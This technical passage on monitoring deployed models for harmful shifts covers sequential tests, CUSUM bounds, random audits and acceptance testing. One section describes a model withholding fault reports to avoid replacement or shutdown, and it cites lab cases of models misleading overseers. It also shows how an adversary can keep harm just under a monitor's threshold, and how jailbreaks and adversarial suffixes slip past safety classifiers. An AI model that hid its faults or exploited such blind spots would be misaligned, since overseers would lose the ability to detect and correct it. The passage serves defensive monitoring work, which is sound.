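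These logs can't show that the instruction caused the drop, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day and the user ran about three times as many sessions a day as before. The work score was also no better in the three days after the fix, at 0.640. This might be because the length limits were still in place. InfoQ mentions another user who found them in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. A customer who sees only the outputs can't easily check whether the limits are gone.

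## Alarms suppressed by an adversary or by the model

If a monitor raises no alarm for a year, the model may be healthy, or something may be hiding its failures from the monitor. Natural shifts, such as a new scanner or a flu season, don't depend on the monitor, but a fraudster may adapt to it, and training can teach a model not to flag its failures. A sequential test's limit on false alarms can hold even when the process reacts to the monitor, but the usual limits on detection delay assume that nobody chose the changed data to avoid detection.

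### Where the two proofs differ

In the betting test described earlier, each case multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda_t(z_t - r)$, for a stake $\lambda_t$, a loss $z_t$ and a limit $r$ on the risk. Given everything that has happened so far, the expected wealth after the next case is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[M_t \mid \text{past}\right] = M_{t-1}\left(1 + \lambda_t\left(\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid \text{past}] - r\right)\right) \le M_{t-1}$$

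The inequality's only assumption about the data is that the expected loss given the past never exceeds $r$. The past includes the monitor's own stakes, wealth and label requests, so the process can respond to all of them. Cao notes that a safe process "may even react to past requests." Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm.

The proof for restarted bets is also short. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector so that, while nothing has changed, its average value at any stopping time is at most the average number of cases seen by then. If the alarm comes when the value reaches 10,000, the average number of cases before a false alarm must be at least 10,000. They suggest imagining an adversary who decides after each case whether to start the change and picks the new data based on the old. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns only streams in which the change has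 not yet happened.

Any limit on the alarm's delay requires an assumption about the data after the change. Suppose the alarm sounds when a bettor's $1 has grown to $20, and the error rate has jumped from 10% to 20%. With the best stake, the natural logarithm of the bettor's wealth then grows by 0.0444 per case on average. It must reach 3.0, the logarithm of 20, so the alarm takes about $3.0/0.0444$, or 67 cases. The operator sets the 3.0, but the 0.0444 depends on the data after the change, and anyone who can shape those data can make it smaller.

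The delay theorems rule out such suppression by assumption. In Cao's theorems, every case after the change comes independently from one fixed distribution, whatever happened before. Shin and colleagues usually make a similar assumption, though they believe future work can relax it. Timans and colleagues prove that their test will eventually raise an alarm if the expected loss exceeds the limit in all but finitely many cases. A single violation makes their null hypothesis false, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a temporary one.

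*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also proves false-alarm guarantees for arbitrary classes of distributions, but bounds the detection delay only under further assumptions. A false-alarm guarantee still holds if someone disables the monitor, because a disabled monitor raises no alarms.

Suppressed alarms have four possible causes: an outsider who shapes the inputs, contaminated reference data, training that penalizes alarms, and a model that withholds a report to serve its own goals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

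### Outsiders who shape the inputs

The theory of suppressed alarms is best developed for outside adversaries. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) points out that classical analyses usually assume the adversary doesn't know about the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) drops that assumption for the CUSUM chart. It proves that an adversary who knows the required average run length can make the detection delay grow linearly with that length instead of logarithmically, but only by keeping the change very small.

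A defender needs to know how much harm can build up before the alarm. For the classifier with a 10% error rate and a chart with an average run length of 10,000 cases, a jump to 30% causes about 8 extra errors before the alarm if the chart is tuned to the actual shift. A jump to 20% causes about 11, and a rise to 12% about 22. By the formulas that Ramtin and colleagues use, no constant rise causes more than about 23 on average with this tuning. If the chart is tuned to 20% instead, the worst case is nearer 40.

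That ceiling rises quickly when the operator makes false alarms rarer. Ramtin and colleagues model the harm per case as the divergence raised to a power $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The largest total harm before detection then grows with the average run length $\gamma$ as

$$\gamma^{1-\rho}$$

For small shifts, the number of extra errors per case is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so $\rho$ is one half. Raising the average run length a hundredfold, to a million cases, therefore raises the ceiling tenfold, to about 230 extra errors. For an accidental jump to 20%, the same change only doubles the extra errors, from about 11 to 21. An operator who expects an adversary should therefore be less willing to raise the threshold to make false alarms rarer.

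The tolerance matters even more, because an adversary can exploit all of it without being detected. If the operator accepts error rates up to 15%, the monitor is not designed to raise an alarm when an adversary holds the rate at 15%. At 1,000 cases a day, that means 50 more errors a day than at a 10% baseline, for as long as the model runs. The operator should therefore set the tolerance at a level of harm they could accept permanently.

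All these figures assume that the chart receives the true errors. If it receives only a proxy, an adversary may be able to change the errors without changing the proxy, and the calculated limit on harm no longer holds.

### Bounds from control systems

Engineers who protect power grids and water systems have studied this problem for two decades. Their detectors predict each sensor reading from a model of the physical process and raise an alarm when the difference between reading and prediction exceeds a threshold. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for calculating how much physical damage an attacker could do without triggering an alarm. Most of this work assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the process, the detector and its threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the possible damage but causes more false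 alarms.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared a CUSUM detector with a chi-squared detector, which tests each reading separately like a Shewhart chart. For a class of attacks that never trigger an alarm, they derived upper bounds on how far the process can stray. Their CUSUM adds up $z_k$, the squared gap between reading and prediction relative to its normal size, and subtracts a constant $b$ each time. If the sum hasn't passed the threshold $\tau$ after $n$ readings, then

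$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k \le nb + \tau$$

With a single sensor, $z_k$ averages 1 when nothing is wrong. A chi-squared detector with one false alarm per 10,000 readings has a threshold of about 15.1, so the sum of $z_k$ over 100 readings could reach 1,510 without an alarm. A CUSUM with $b = 2$ and $\tau = 24$ raises false alarms no more often, but it limits the sum to 224. Accumulating evidence therefore protects against a persistent adversary as well as against slow drift.

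*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) shows that tracking only how often the detector raises an alarm does not limit the harm an attack can do. The harm is limited if the mean and covariance of the manipulated signal are finite, and the paper suggests extra detectors for these quantities. A hospital that logs only its monitor's alarms has the same weakness, so it should also keep the underlying scores.

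A defender can also use such bounds before anything has gone wrong. *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) estimates the shortest time in which an undetected attacker could cause damage, starting from the system's current state. If that time becomes short, operators get a warning even though the detector has not raised an alarm.

These results are strong, but they depend on linear equations that describe the physical process well. No such equations connect a language model's inputs to the harm its answers cause. The theory also has its own two-worlds problem because, according to Anand and colleagues, an attacker who knows the system exactly and can alter both the sensor readings and the control commands is provably undetectable. The attacks they cite in Ukraine, Australia, Europe and Israel show that infrastructure has real adversaries,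 but not that they evaded detectors of this kind.

### Contaminated reference data

An alarm compares present performance with a baseline, so an incorrect baseline can keep it from going off. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, for example, the alarm level depends on labeled reference cases. Suppose a model errs on 100 of 1,000 reference cases, and someone changes the labels of another 30 so that correct answers count as errors. The measured error rate rises from 10% to 13%. With a tolerance of five points, and ignoring sampling error, the alarm level rises from 15% to 18%. A sustained error rate of 17% would then no longer trigger the alarm.

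The false-alarm guarantee would still formally hold, because it is relative to whatever distribution the reference sample came from.

This arithmetic shows what contamination could do, but not that anyone has done it deliberately. Accidental cases are easier to find. A baseline built on noisy labels, like those from NIH, could let real deterioration go undetected.

Altering 3% of the reference cases can move the measured error rate by at most three percentage points. An operator can have independent experts relabel a random 100 of the 1,000 cases. If 30 labels are wrong, this has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. A fixed limit on the error rate, which Cao uses, doesn't depend on reference data, provided that whoever chose the limit didn't derive it from the same bad labels.

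Adversaries can also corrupt the stream itself. Shin and colleagues describe an e-detector that remains valid when an adversary alters a limited share of the observations, but here too, "valid" means that it controls false alarms.

### Training that penalizes alarms

Training can teach a model not to report its own faults, even if the model has no aims of its own. Suppose developers train a model to report faults, with a reward of 1 for a correct report and a penalty of 4 for a false one. The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting only when the chance of a fault is above 80%, because at 80% the expected reward and penalty are equal ($0.8 \times 1 = 0.2 \times 4$). That threshold may be sensible, but correct reports are hard to reward if nobody knows which faults were real, whereas needless alarms annoy people immediately. If training penalizes false reports and never rewards correct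 ones, the best policy is never to report anything.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. If an operator tries five versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest alarms, the alarm count alone can't show whether that version is the healthiest or the least sensitive.

The best direct evidence is that preference training made one language model, Olmo, less likely to report a disturbance that it could still often locate. The study was careful, but it covered only one model, and the training wasn't designed to affect alarms. How often training has this effect on commercial models is unknown.

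Developers can reduce the risk by scoring missed faults as well as false alarms, which requires examples with known faults. They can also keep the monitor's output out of the training reward. If the monitor never influences training, training does not favor outputs for avoiding alarms, though the monitor still becomes outdated when the model changes.

### A model that withholds a report

A model might also detect a fault and withhold the report to avoid a consequence, such as being replaced. Unlike a habit learned in training, this silence would depend on the consequences the model expects. The same model might report a fault if the report would only be logged, but deny it if the report would lead to a shutdown.

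The evidence for this is the weakest of the four. Language models have sometimes misled their overseers in laboratory tests that gave them a reason to, so the behavior is possible. Those tests don't show how common it is in ordinary use, or that any deployed model has hidden its own degradation. Most failures to report have simpler explanations. For example, the compressed models described earlier often didn't report their compression, but nothing suggests that they gained anything by not reporting it.

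Most deployed models arguably have no motive to hide anything, and a mammography classifier surely has none. It maps an image to a score, it has no information about the monitor, and nothing in its operation depends on whether an alarm goes off. For a hospital that runs such a model, new scanners are a much greater concern than deception.

But the reply covers only one of the four sources. A fraudster has a motive to suppress alarms even if the fraud detector has none. Contaminated labels and badly designed rewards can suppress them without anyone intending it, and a company that sells a model may prefer a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. The reply is also weaker for language models that work as agents, which may be able to read about their own monitoring or edit the files it relies on. An operator can't find out whether a model is suppressing alarms by asking it, since it would give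 the same answer either way.

### Random audits

Random audits work against all four sources because they don't depend on the monitor's signals or on the model's cooperation. Suppose an operator audits each output with a probability of 1%, using a fresh random draw each time. If every output is harmful, the first audited one comes after 100 outputs on average. The chance of having audited at least one of $n$ harmful outputs is

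$$1 - 0.99^n$$

This chance reaches 50% after 69 harmful outputs and 99% after about 460. At 1,000 cases a day, 460 harmful outputs take less than half a day if every output is harmful. If only one in ten is harmful, they take about 4,600 cases, or nearly five days.

This calculation supplies part of what the delay theorems lack. Each harmful output has a 1% chance of being audited whatever came before it, so on average at most 99 harmful outputs go unaudited before the first one is audited. This bound holds however the model or an outsider times them. Pausing them for a month, for example, delays the harm along with the audit.

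It holds only under certain conditions:

- The model can't predict the audit. The safest arrangement is to save the output first and make the random draw afterward, so that nothing in the prompt or the timing can give the audit away.
- The model can't alter the label. A radiologist should reread the original image without the model's explanation, and the saved outputs should be somewhere the model can't edit them.
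- The reviewer recognizes the harm. If reviewers miss one harmful output in five, a 99% chance of catching one takes about 570 harmful outputs instead of 460.

A single audited output is enough to show degradation only if a healthy model would almost never produce it, such as an invented test result. If a healthy model errs on 10% of cases, one audited error doesn't show degradation, so the operator has to chart audited errors over time. The usual calculation of how long such a chart takes to detect degradation assumes that the higher error rate persists, so unlike the single-output case, it offers no protection against deliberately timed errors.

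After an accidental fault, the average wait for the next audit is twice as long with random draws as with a fixed schedule of one audit every hundred cases, assuming the same average rate, and the random wait has no maximum. But a process that learns the fixed schedule can behave well on every hundredth case, so the audits detect nothing. Random draws are therefore worth the longer average wait for an agent that might infer the schedule, while either method is adequate for a simple classifier.

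Control engineers use secret randomness in a similar way. In *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the device that acts on a physical process adds small, secret random signals to its commands, and honest sensor readings have to show the effects of those signals. A malicious sensor can't separate the signals from ordinary noise. The paper proves that any distortion such a sensor introduces without being detected must be essentially zero in the mean-square sense, but this method also fails if the signals leak.

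Auditing 1% of outputs is likely to catch harm only if it recurs many times. A single harmful output escapes the audit with a probability of 99%, and ten all escape with a probability of about 90%. The operator can audit high-stakes cases more often, for example by checking every recommendation to stop a patient's treatment. If even one harmful output would be unacceptable, someone has to check each case before anyone acts on it.

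## Testing a monitor and responding to its alarms

Harmful shifts are rare, so an operator can learn little about a monitor's quality from its record in use. They can learn more by running the monitor on recorded data with shifts added at known times. The test has to measure detections and false alarms at the same threshold, since it is easy to get a good result on either one alone.

### An acceptance test

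1. Before seeing any results, fix the tolerance, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the deadline for detection and the share of harmful shifts that the monitor may miss.
2. Set the alarm threshold on one part of the quiet data, meaning data from periods when labels confirmed acceptable performance.
3. Replay the other quiet periods in their original order and count the alarms. Release each label only when it would have arrived in practice.
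4. Copy each of these quiet streams and inject a shift of known size into the copy at a random time. The unchanged stream serves as the control.
5. Count a detection only if the alarm comes between the start of the shift and the deadline, and the control stays quiet up to the deadline.
6. Accept the monitor only if the confidence bounds on these rates, and not just the rates themselves, meet the requirements. After any change to the threshold, repeat the test on new quiet data.

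Testing a threshold on the same data used to set it hides false alarms. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) reimplemented WATCH, the pair of martingales described earlier, and chose a threshold that gave no false alarms on one set of quiet streams. The monitor then gave false alarms on two of five new quiet streams.

Shuffling the data also hides false alarms. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data had false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two streams in their original order. Setting the thresholds on unshuffled data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then had almost no power to detect the injected change. An operator who tested only on shuffled data would have accepted detectors that don't work.

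The replay needs realistic label delays because they directly lengthen the detection delay. When Oda held back labels by 1,000 cases, the delay in detecting a changed relation between input and label rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300. Holding them back by 2,000 cases raised it to 3,300.

The monitor also has to be tested with the model it will monitor. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran the drift detector DDM on the errors of different classifiers on the same artificial data. False alarms were about 238,000 cases apart on average with one classifier and about 1,400 apart with another.

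### Which shifts to inject

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* injects four kinds of change into real data. It drops some cases of one class, relabels one class as another, reorders the input features, or removes cases in which a feature exceeds its median. Each change is sudden or gradual and starts at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through the stream. Each test has 50 trials. The framework first shuffles the data to remove any existing drift, but this also removes seasonal patterns and clusters. Using an unaltered copy of the same stream as a paired control makes shuffling unnecessary, because existing drift affects both copies.

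The results show why testing a monitor on one kind of change isn't enough. A detector that monitors only the inputs ranked first of 14 on every dataset when features suddenly changed places, but its average rank was 13.1 when classes were relabeled. No label-free monitor can pass the relabeling test, but running it reminds everyone that the monitor can't detect this kind of change.

For a classifier with a 10% error rate and a tolerance of five points, a reasonable set of test shifts would include rises in the error rate to 20% and 30%, a gradual rise, a rise to 13%, and a change in the inputs that does not change the error rate. The last two keep the error rate within the tolerance, so any alarms they cause are false.

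Test results should report alarms on benign shifts separately. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, simulated a fault-free system at three levels of demand. Their detector took its baseline from the middle level, where it raised no alarms in 15 checks. At the other two levels, it raised 29 alarms in 30 checks. Someone who wants to hear only about faults would count these as false alarms, a rate of 64% across all 45 checks, but they would be useful to someone who wants to know when the baseline no longer fits.

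### A test of 800 streams

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor on four safety classifiers, which estimate how likely a prompt to a language model is to be harmful. The monitor compared a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the shares of the two sets of scores that fall below it. The alarm threshold was the 97th percentile of the statistic's highest values in each of 50 quiet streams.

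Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted sets:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- prompts in mixed languages
- harmful passages inside long texts
- public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards
- harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens optimized to make a classifier score them as safe

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 streams. Each had a control of 500 other harmless prompts.

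| First alarm in the shifted stream | Control | Streams |
|---|---|---|
| After the shift began | Quiet | 694 |
| After the shift began | Alarm | 38 |
| Before the shift began | Quiet | 61 |
| Before the shift began | Alarm | 7 |

All 800 shifted streams raised an alarm, but reporting this as 100% detection would be misleading. Excluding the early alarms lowers the detection rate to 91.5%, and requiring that the control raise no alarm lowers it to 86.8%.

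Among the 694 valid detections, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The shorter window gave slightly more false alarms. The average delay also varied with the classifier and the shift, from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on mixed languages.

The 106 failures were most common in the streams with adversarial suffixes, where 24% of tests failed, compared with 7% to 15% for the other shifts. DeBERTa failed 13 of its 40 tests with suffixes, and Llama Guard failed 11. The suffixes can't have caused the higher failure rate, because every failure involved an alarm before they appeared or on a control that never contained them. Leong did not find the cause. Chance may have played a part, since each threshold came from only 50 quiet streams and all the controls contained the same 500 prompts. One of the streams used to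 set each threshold also contained those prompts, so the false-alarm rates don't come from independent data.

The monitor raised 113 false alarms in about 320,000 monitored prompts from the controls and the harmless parts of the shifted streams, or one per 2,800 prompts. This total excludes prompts processed before the monitor could raise an alarm, which took twice its window length. Including them would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. A service that handles 1,000 prompts a day would have a false alarm about every three days.

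These tests also checked whether the scores changed, not whether the classifiers got worse. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so a classifier that classified them all correctly would also have set off the alarm. In a separate test, Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes that had made DeBERTa misclassify them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed this shift in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

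Another test changed only the mix of harmless prompts, adding sources such as code and creative writing. This raised the monitor's false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold using the new mix lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Injected shifts need checking as well. The test software cut every shifted text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. The cut also removed the suffix from four of the 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa. Operators should inspect examples as the model receives them and use labels to measure how much each shift raises the error rate.

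### Reporting delays

A mean delay can make a worse monitor look better, because it usually covers only the shifts that the monitor detected. Suppose one monitor detects 50 of 100 shifts after 40 cases and misses the rest. Another detects the same 50 after 40 cases and the other 50 after 200. The first has a mean delay of 40 cases and the second 120, although the second is never slower. It's better to report the share of all injected shifts that the monitor had detected after 40 cases, after 200, and so on up to the deadline. The first monitor would score 50% at both points, and the second would score 50% and then 100%.

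Single summary scores have a similar problem. Iovine and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of shifts it detects, the share of its alarms that are true, and one minus its delay as a fraction of the longest delay allowed. A monitor scores 0.5 if it detects every shift halfway to the deadline without false alarms. It also scores 0.5 if it immediately detects half the shifts without false alarms, or immediately detects all of them but half its alarms are false. A driverless car might be able to use the monitor with false alarms but not the one that misses half the shifts, so it helps that Iovine and colleagues also report the three parts separately. They count further alarms about the same shift as repeats, not false alarms.

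### How much quiet data a claim needs

Suppose an operator claims that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 steps. If the true rate per step is $p$, the probability of no alarm in $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim with 95% confidence, a silent run must be long enough that its probability would be at most 5% at the claimed limit:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

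For $p = 1/10{,}000$, this takes about 30,000 steps without an alarm. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* treats the same problem for medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and allows other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the operator needs about 46,000 steps without an alarm. If one false alarm occurs during the test, 95% confidence takes about 47,000 steps in total, and if two occur, it takes about 63,000.

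The calculation assumes that false alarms are equally likely throughout, so the quiet data have to cover the conditions in which the monitor will be used. A month of summer data can't support a claim about the flu season. Replaying the same 500 cases 60 times isn't enough either, because it adds no new cases.

At 1,000 cases a day, 30,000 steps take a month, but they take more than eight years for a chart that receives ten audited labels a day. An operator with so few labels can't establish the false-alarm rate by testing and has to rely on a mathematical guarantee or a simulation, using the replay to check for gross errors.

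Small trials support only weak claims. Leong tried a betting test on 40 quiet streams, and it raised no alarms, but the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 8.8% per stream.

### What a report on a monitor should state

- The loss, the tolerance and the source of the baseline, so that readers know what an alarm claims.
- The model version, the threshold, the window and the label delay used in the test.
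- The amount of quiet data and the period it covers, with the number of alarms and an upper bound on the false-alarm rate.
- The share of shifts detected by each deadline, for each kind and size of shift, along with the early alarms and the alarms on controls.
- The alarms raised by benign shifts.
- The cases that the monitor could not assess. Zhu and Chang had too little reference data for 17 of the 72 parts of their system and recorded these as "not evaluated." Listing them as healthy would have been misleading.
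- The conditions that the monitor can't recognize, which NHTSA also asked Tesla to list. For the safety classifiers' monitor, these include attacks that make harmful prompts score like harmless ones.

A report on a monitor's tests should also say what happens when the monitor gets no valid signal. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate the safety of 100 prompts, with each reply limited to 16 tokens. The models used all their tokens on hidden reasoning and returned no valid ratings. With 500 tokens, each model returned at least 99 valid ratings. Software that treats an empty reply as "safe" would let every harmful prompt through when this happens, so a missing score should trigger an alarm.

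### Confirming an alarm and limiting the harm

If labels are available, the operator should check an alarm on a random sample of new cases, because the cases that triggered it would contain unusually many errors even if the alarm were false. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 15% and the model gets 40 of 200 new cases wrong. If the true rate were 15%, 40 or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time, so the shift is probably harmful. Getting 20 wrong would be about equally strong evidence that the rate is below the limit, and getting 30 wrong would not show whether it is above or below.

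Until the labels arrive, the operator can fall back on another method, such as human review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs and on how often alarms are true. For the lender in the earlier example, a harmful shift costs $200,000 a month. If manual review costs $50,000 a month and prevents the whole loss, it saves money on average when the alarm has more than a 25% chance of being true. The model should keep running in the background so that there are new answers to check.

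Rolling back to an earlier version helps if an update to the model or its software caused the fault, but not if a new medical guideline did, because the earlier version would make the same errors.

Retraining requires labels, which may be scarce just after a shift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes that a system should alert people without retraining when it detects drift but has too few labels to retrain safely, or when the model hasn't degraded enough to justify retraining. The alert also makes the system more sensitive to further signs of trouble for a set period. If enough labels arrive while the detector still signals drift, the system retrains the model.

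### Finding the cause

Oda recommends retraining when the relation between input and label has changed, and collecting data when the new inputs barely overlap with the old. In one simulation where that relation changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. In another, where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, but the original model was still accurate on the new inputs. Retraining may be worthwhile even when only the inputs have changed, for example if a hospital starts to admit elderly patients for whom its model predicts poorly.

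The labels may also be at fault. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers a model that outlines brain lesions and does worse at a new hospital, perhaps because the scanner is different or the radiologists there mark lesions differently. It divides the drop between such causes using Shapley values, which average each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) look for a subgroup with an unacceptable drop, then for the variables that explain it, so that a repair can target the affected patients.

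Several faults can occur together, and the most visible one may not matter most. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, ranks repairs before current labels arrive. Its main example is a music service's model that predicts which customers will cancel. If recorded listening falls, customers may be losing interest, or a failed link between two databases may have replaced their activity with zeros. The method separates the two explanations as follows:

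1. Take older cases with known labels and reproduce the current data faults in them, for example by deleting customer profiles at the current rate.
2. Reweight these cases to match today's customers, using only data that the faults haven't affected.
3. Run the model on the altered cases to estimate its current performance.
4. Undo one fault, run the model again and record the improvement.

If $V$ is the model's performance, the estimated gain from repairing fault $j$ is

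$$\text{gain}_j = V(\text{current customers, fault } j \text{ repaired}) - V(\text{current customers, all faults})$$

The researchers introduced five faults into 12 weeks of real data, where labels took 37 days to arrive. In week 6, the link to customer profiles failed for a substantial share of cases, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment categories would have helped most. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the best repair, and the method identified it. Without reweighting, that repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, updating old activity data would have lowered the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

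Reweighting reduced the average error of the estimated gains in every comparison. For missing data in the music example, it cut the error from 2.4 to 1.6 points of F1. However, the researchers simulated the faults and, in these comparisons, specified for the method which ones were present. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The method is a good way to decide what to repair first, but its estimate of current performance can't replace labels.

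### Resetting the baseline

After a repair, or a benign shift that is likely to last, the monitor needs new reference data. Oda resets the reference to the period after the shift. This is reasonable for the inputs, but the limit on the error rate should stay the same unless the operator deliberately chooses a new one.

Each reset also starts a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. To limit the total chance to 5% over any number of resets, Oda suggests giving the $r$th test a share of that 5% proportional to $1/r^2$. The first test then gets about 3.0% and the tenth about 0.03%. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20% and the bettor uses the ideal stake, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 80 cases in the first test and 180 in the tenth.

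A retrained model or a new threshold changes the signals that the monitor receives, so the operator has to repeat the acceptance test before relying on the monitor again. That test should include the data from the incident, since they contain a real harmful shift that the operator has confirmed with labels.
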